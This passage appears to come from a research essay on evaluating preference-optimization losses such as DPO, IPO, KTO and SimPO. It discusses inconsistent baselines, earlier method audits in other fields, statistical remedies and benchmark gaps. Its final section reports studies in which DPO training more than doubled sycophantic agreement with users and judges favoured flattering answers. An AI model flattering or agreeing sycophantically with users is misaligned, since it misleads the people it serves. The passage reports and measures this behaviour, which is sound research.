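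Describing each paper's method as a set of settings shows relationships that are hard to see from the names. Regularized Preference Optimization and Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization use the same code for the loss, with SFT weights of 0.005 and 1.0 respectively. Even that difference may only reflect whether the code sums or averages over tokens.

TRL's documentation can also mislead researchers. For IPO, it gives a learning rate of 1e-2 "to reproduce the paper's setting", which is 10,000 times the rate in its DPO recipe, but *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that the IPO paper has no recipe for training language models. The documentation also gives DPO's formula for the paired version of BCO, although the DPO trainer page correctly describes a classifier that scores the two responses separately. A researcher who takes baselines from TRL can therefore end up with the wrong learning rate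 or the wrong formula even though the code is correct.

### Three earlier audits

Other areas of machine learning have also produced long lists of named methods, which researchers eventually tested together. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared losses for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested losses for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together.

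The third case is optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared them in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared them for language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

| Audit | Methods | Amount of testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | 7 GAN losses | Wide search on four datasets, then 50 seeds for the best setting | None consistently beat the original non-saturating loss |
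| Musgrave and colleagues | More than a dozen metric-learning losses | 50 search steps per loss, then 10 final runs | Gains over old losses were marginal |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 15 optimizers | Over 50,000 runs on eight tasks, with four tuning budgets | No clear winner, and Adam remained competitive |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers | Four model sizes, each optimizer tuned | The best speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew |

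Lucic and colleagues found that losses differed a great deal on each dataset, but no loss was best on all of them. The WGAN-GP loss did much better than the original on photographs of faces, with an error score of about 30 against 55, but much worse on handwritten digits, with about 20 against 7. Preference losses show a similar pattern, with SimPO ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and behind on GSM8K.

Metric learning is the closest precedent. Papers in that field had reported more than twice the accuracy of the oldest methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that many of these papers had changed the network as well as the loss, or had tuned settings on the test set. After equal tuning on a dataset of bird photographs, all the losses produced a correct nearest match for roughly 63% to 68% of images, with the 2006 contrastive loss at the top of that range. Papers that propose preference optimization variants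 usually hold the model fixed, but they also often tune settings on the benchmark they report.

The effects of these audits are harder to establish than their findings. Leading GANs of the following years, such as StyleGAN, returned to the original loss with an added penalty and improved mostly through architecture and scale. But StyleGAN appeared too soon after the GAN audit to credit the audit with this change. Musgrave maintains a software library that lets users swap one metric-learning loss for another, much as TRL does for preference losses. New losses continued to appear in both fields.

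Optimizer research changed the most. Schneider and Hennig helped create AlgoPerf, a public benchmark that measures how long each method takes to reach a fixed target and limits how much it can be tuned. In its first competition, in 2024, a method called Distributed Shampoo trained models about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues later found that tuning AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed compared with a widely copied recipe, a larger gain than any new optimizer achieved over tuned AdamW. Some new optimizers were still faster than tuned AdamW, however. One of them, Muon, first became known through a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss, and developers have since used it for very large models. Stricter testing therefore identified a few new optimizers that work, as well as discrediting others.

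The analogy between optimizers and preference losses fails in one important respect. Optimizers can be ranked by how fast they bring the same loss to a target value, but preference losses change the objective. DPO and IPO have different optimal policies, and their loss values can't be compared directly. Researchers have to use an outside measure, such as a judge model's verdict, and the ranking may change with the measure. Some variants can also do something DPO can't, such as KTO's training on unpaired labels, so a tie on paired data doesn't make them redundant.

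Preference losses are also easier to audit because a preference run takes hours, while pretraining takes weeks. This makes repeated runs practical, but no comparison of preference losses has matched the 50 seeds that Lucic and colleagues used. Their study took nearly seven GPU-years on the hardware of its day. The comparison of eight losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues took 1.8 GPU-years on much faster processors.

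### Remedies and their costs

Giving every method an equal hyperparameter search budget would probably help most, since tuning alone changed DPO's results by more than most variants claim to improve on them. Recent papers still don't do this. *GAW-PO*, from October 2026, takes its baselines' settings from published recipes. It runs IPO at τ = 0.1 because DPO uses β = 0.1, although the two losses start out alike only at τ = 0.025. It runs KTO at a learning rate of 1e-6, the highest that TRL's manual recommends for β = 0.1, while KTO's developers suggest starting at 5e-6. SimPO didn't learn at its published learning rate, so *GAW-PO* switched to the rate it used for most of the other methods. None of these choices is careless, but published recipes conflict, and only a search can settle which one suits a given model and dataset.

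*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that fair comparisons are practical. It compares datasets rather than losses, but it tries the same four learning rates and two values of β for each dataset. The paper also re-evaluates the rival Tülu 3 model with its own version of the evaluation code and reports slightly higher scores than the published ones. Stopping weak settings early would reduce the compute needed for a similar search over preference losses.

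Repeating runs with several seeds costs more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two methods at the usual 5% level, each needs about

n ≈ 16 · (σ/d)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1 point, a difference of 2 points takes about 4 runs per method and a difference of 1 point takes about 16. Seeds therefore suit large claims better than small ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one seed for its main comparisons and gives cost as the reason. In one of its tests, β-DPO beat DPO on 57.6% of 224 prompts. The choice of prompts alone gives that figure a 95% interval of about 51% to 64%, so more prompts would help as well as more seeds.

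Searching with one seed, then repeating only each method's winning setting with more seeds, takes the least compute. Lucic and colleagues did this, but Mahadik and colleagues didn't repeat their winning settings.

Publishing every run in a tuning search takes almost no extra work. Readers could see how many settings each method had and how far its best score stood above the rest, and later researchers could start from the whole table instead of one recommended value. Mahadik and colleagues released such data for DPO. If authors did the same for the losses they propose, it would be harder to present the best of 20 tries as a typical result.

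Researchers can check in an afternoon whether a new method is equivalent to an existing one before naming it. Opal offers one procedure, though its results work better for rankings than for trained models. A simpler test is whether some combination of existing TRL settings reproduces the new loss. If one does, the paper can describe the method as that combination. These checks would reduce duplicate names but wouldn't show whether a method works, so the benefit is probably modest.

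Reporting results by component would make them easier to reuse, because developers adopt individual components. A loss that makes three changes to DPO has eight possible combinations of those changes, counting plain DPO, so testing each with nine settings takes 72 runs. Removing one change at a time from the full method takes five versions, counting the full method and plain DPO, or 45 runs. The smaller design misses some interactions between changes, which RainbowPO's tests showed can be large, but it is enough to tell whether one change produces most of the gain.

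Authors can adopt all of these measures on their own, but those who do will tend to report smaller gains than those who don't. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring at least as much hyperparameter search for the baselines as for the new method, and a refutations track would give other researchers a reason to check published results.

### What chat scores leave out

Even with better controls, the benchmarks might not measure what alignment researchers care about. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard don't test whether a model admits uncertainty, corrects a user's mistake or refuses a dangerous request, and the judge may even rate flattering answers higher.

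*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models sycophantically agree with users at each stage of training. Despite the title, the preference stage it analyses in Olmo 3 uses DPO, not CPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase. The DPO data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The choice of data thus affected honesty in a way that Olmo 3's developers could easily have missed if they had looked only at chat scores.

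The loss may matter in the same way. In the safety experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO did harm where KTO and ORPO did not, although unequal learning rates could be the cause. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that PPO, DPO and SimPO can lead models to express different values even when the preference data is the same. Two losses that perform equally well on chat could therefore still differ in safety. To find out, researchers would have to tune each loss equally, then measure refusals, false agreement and expressed values before and after training with it.
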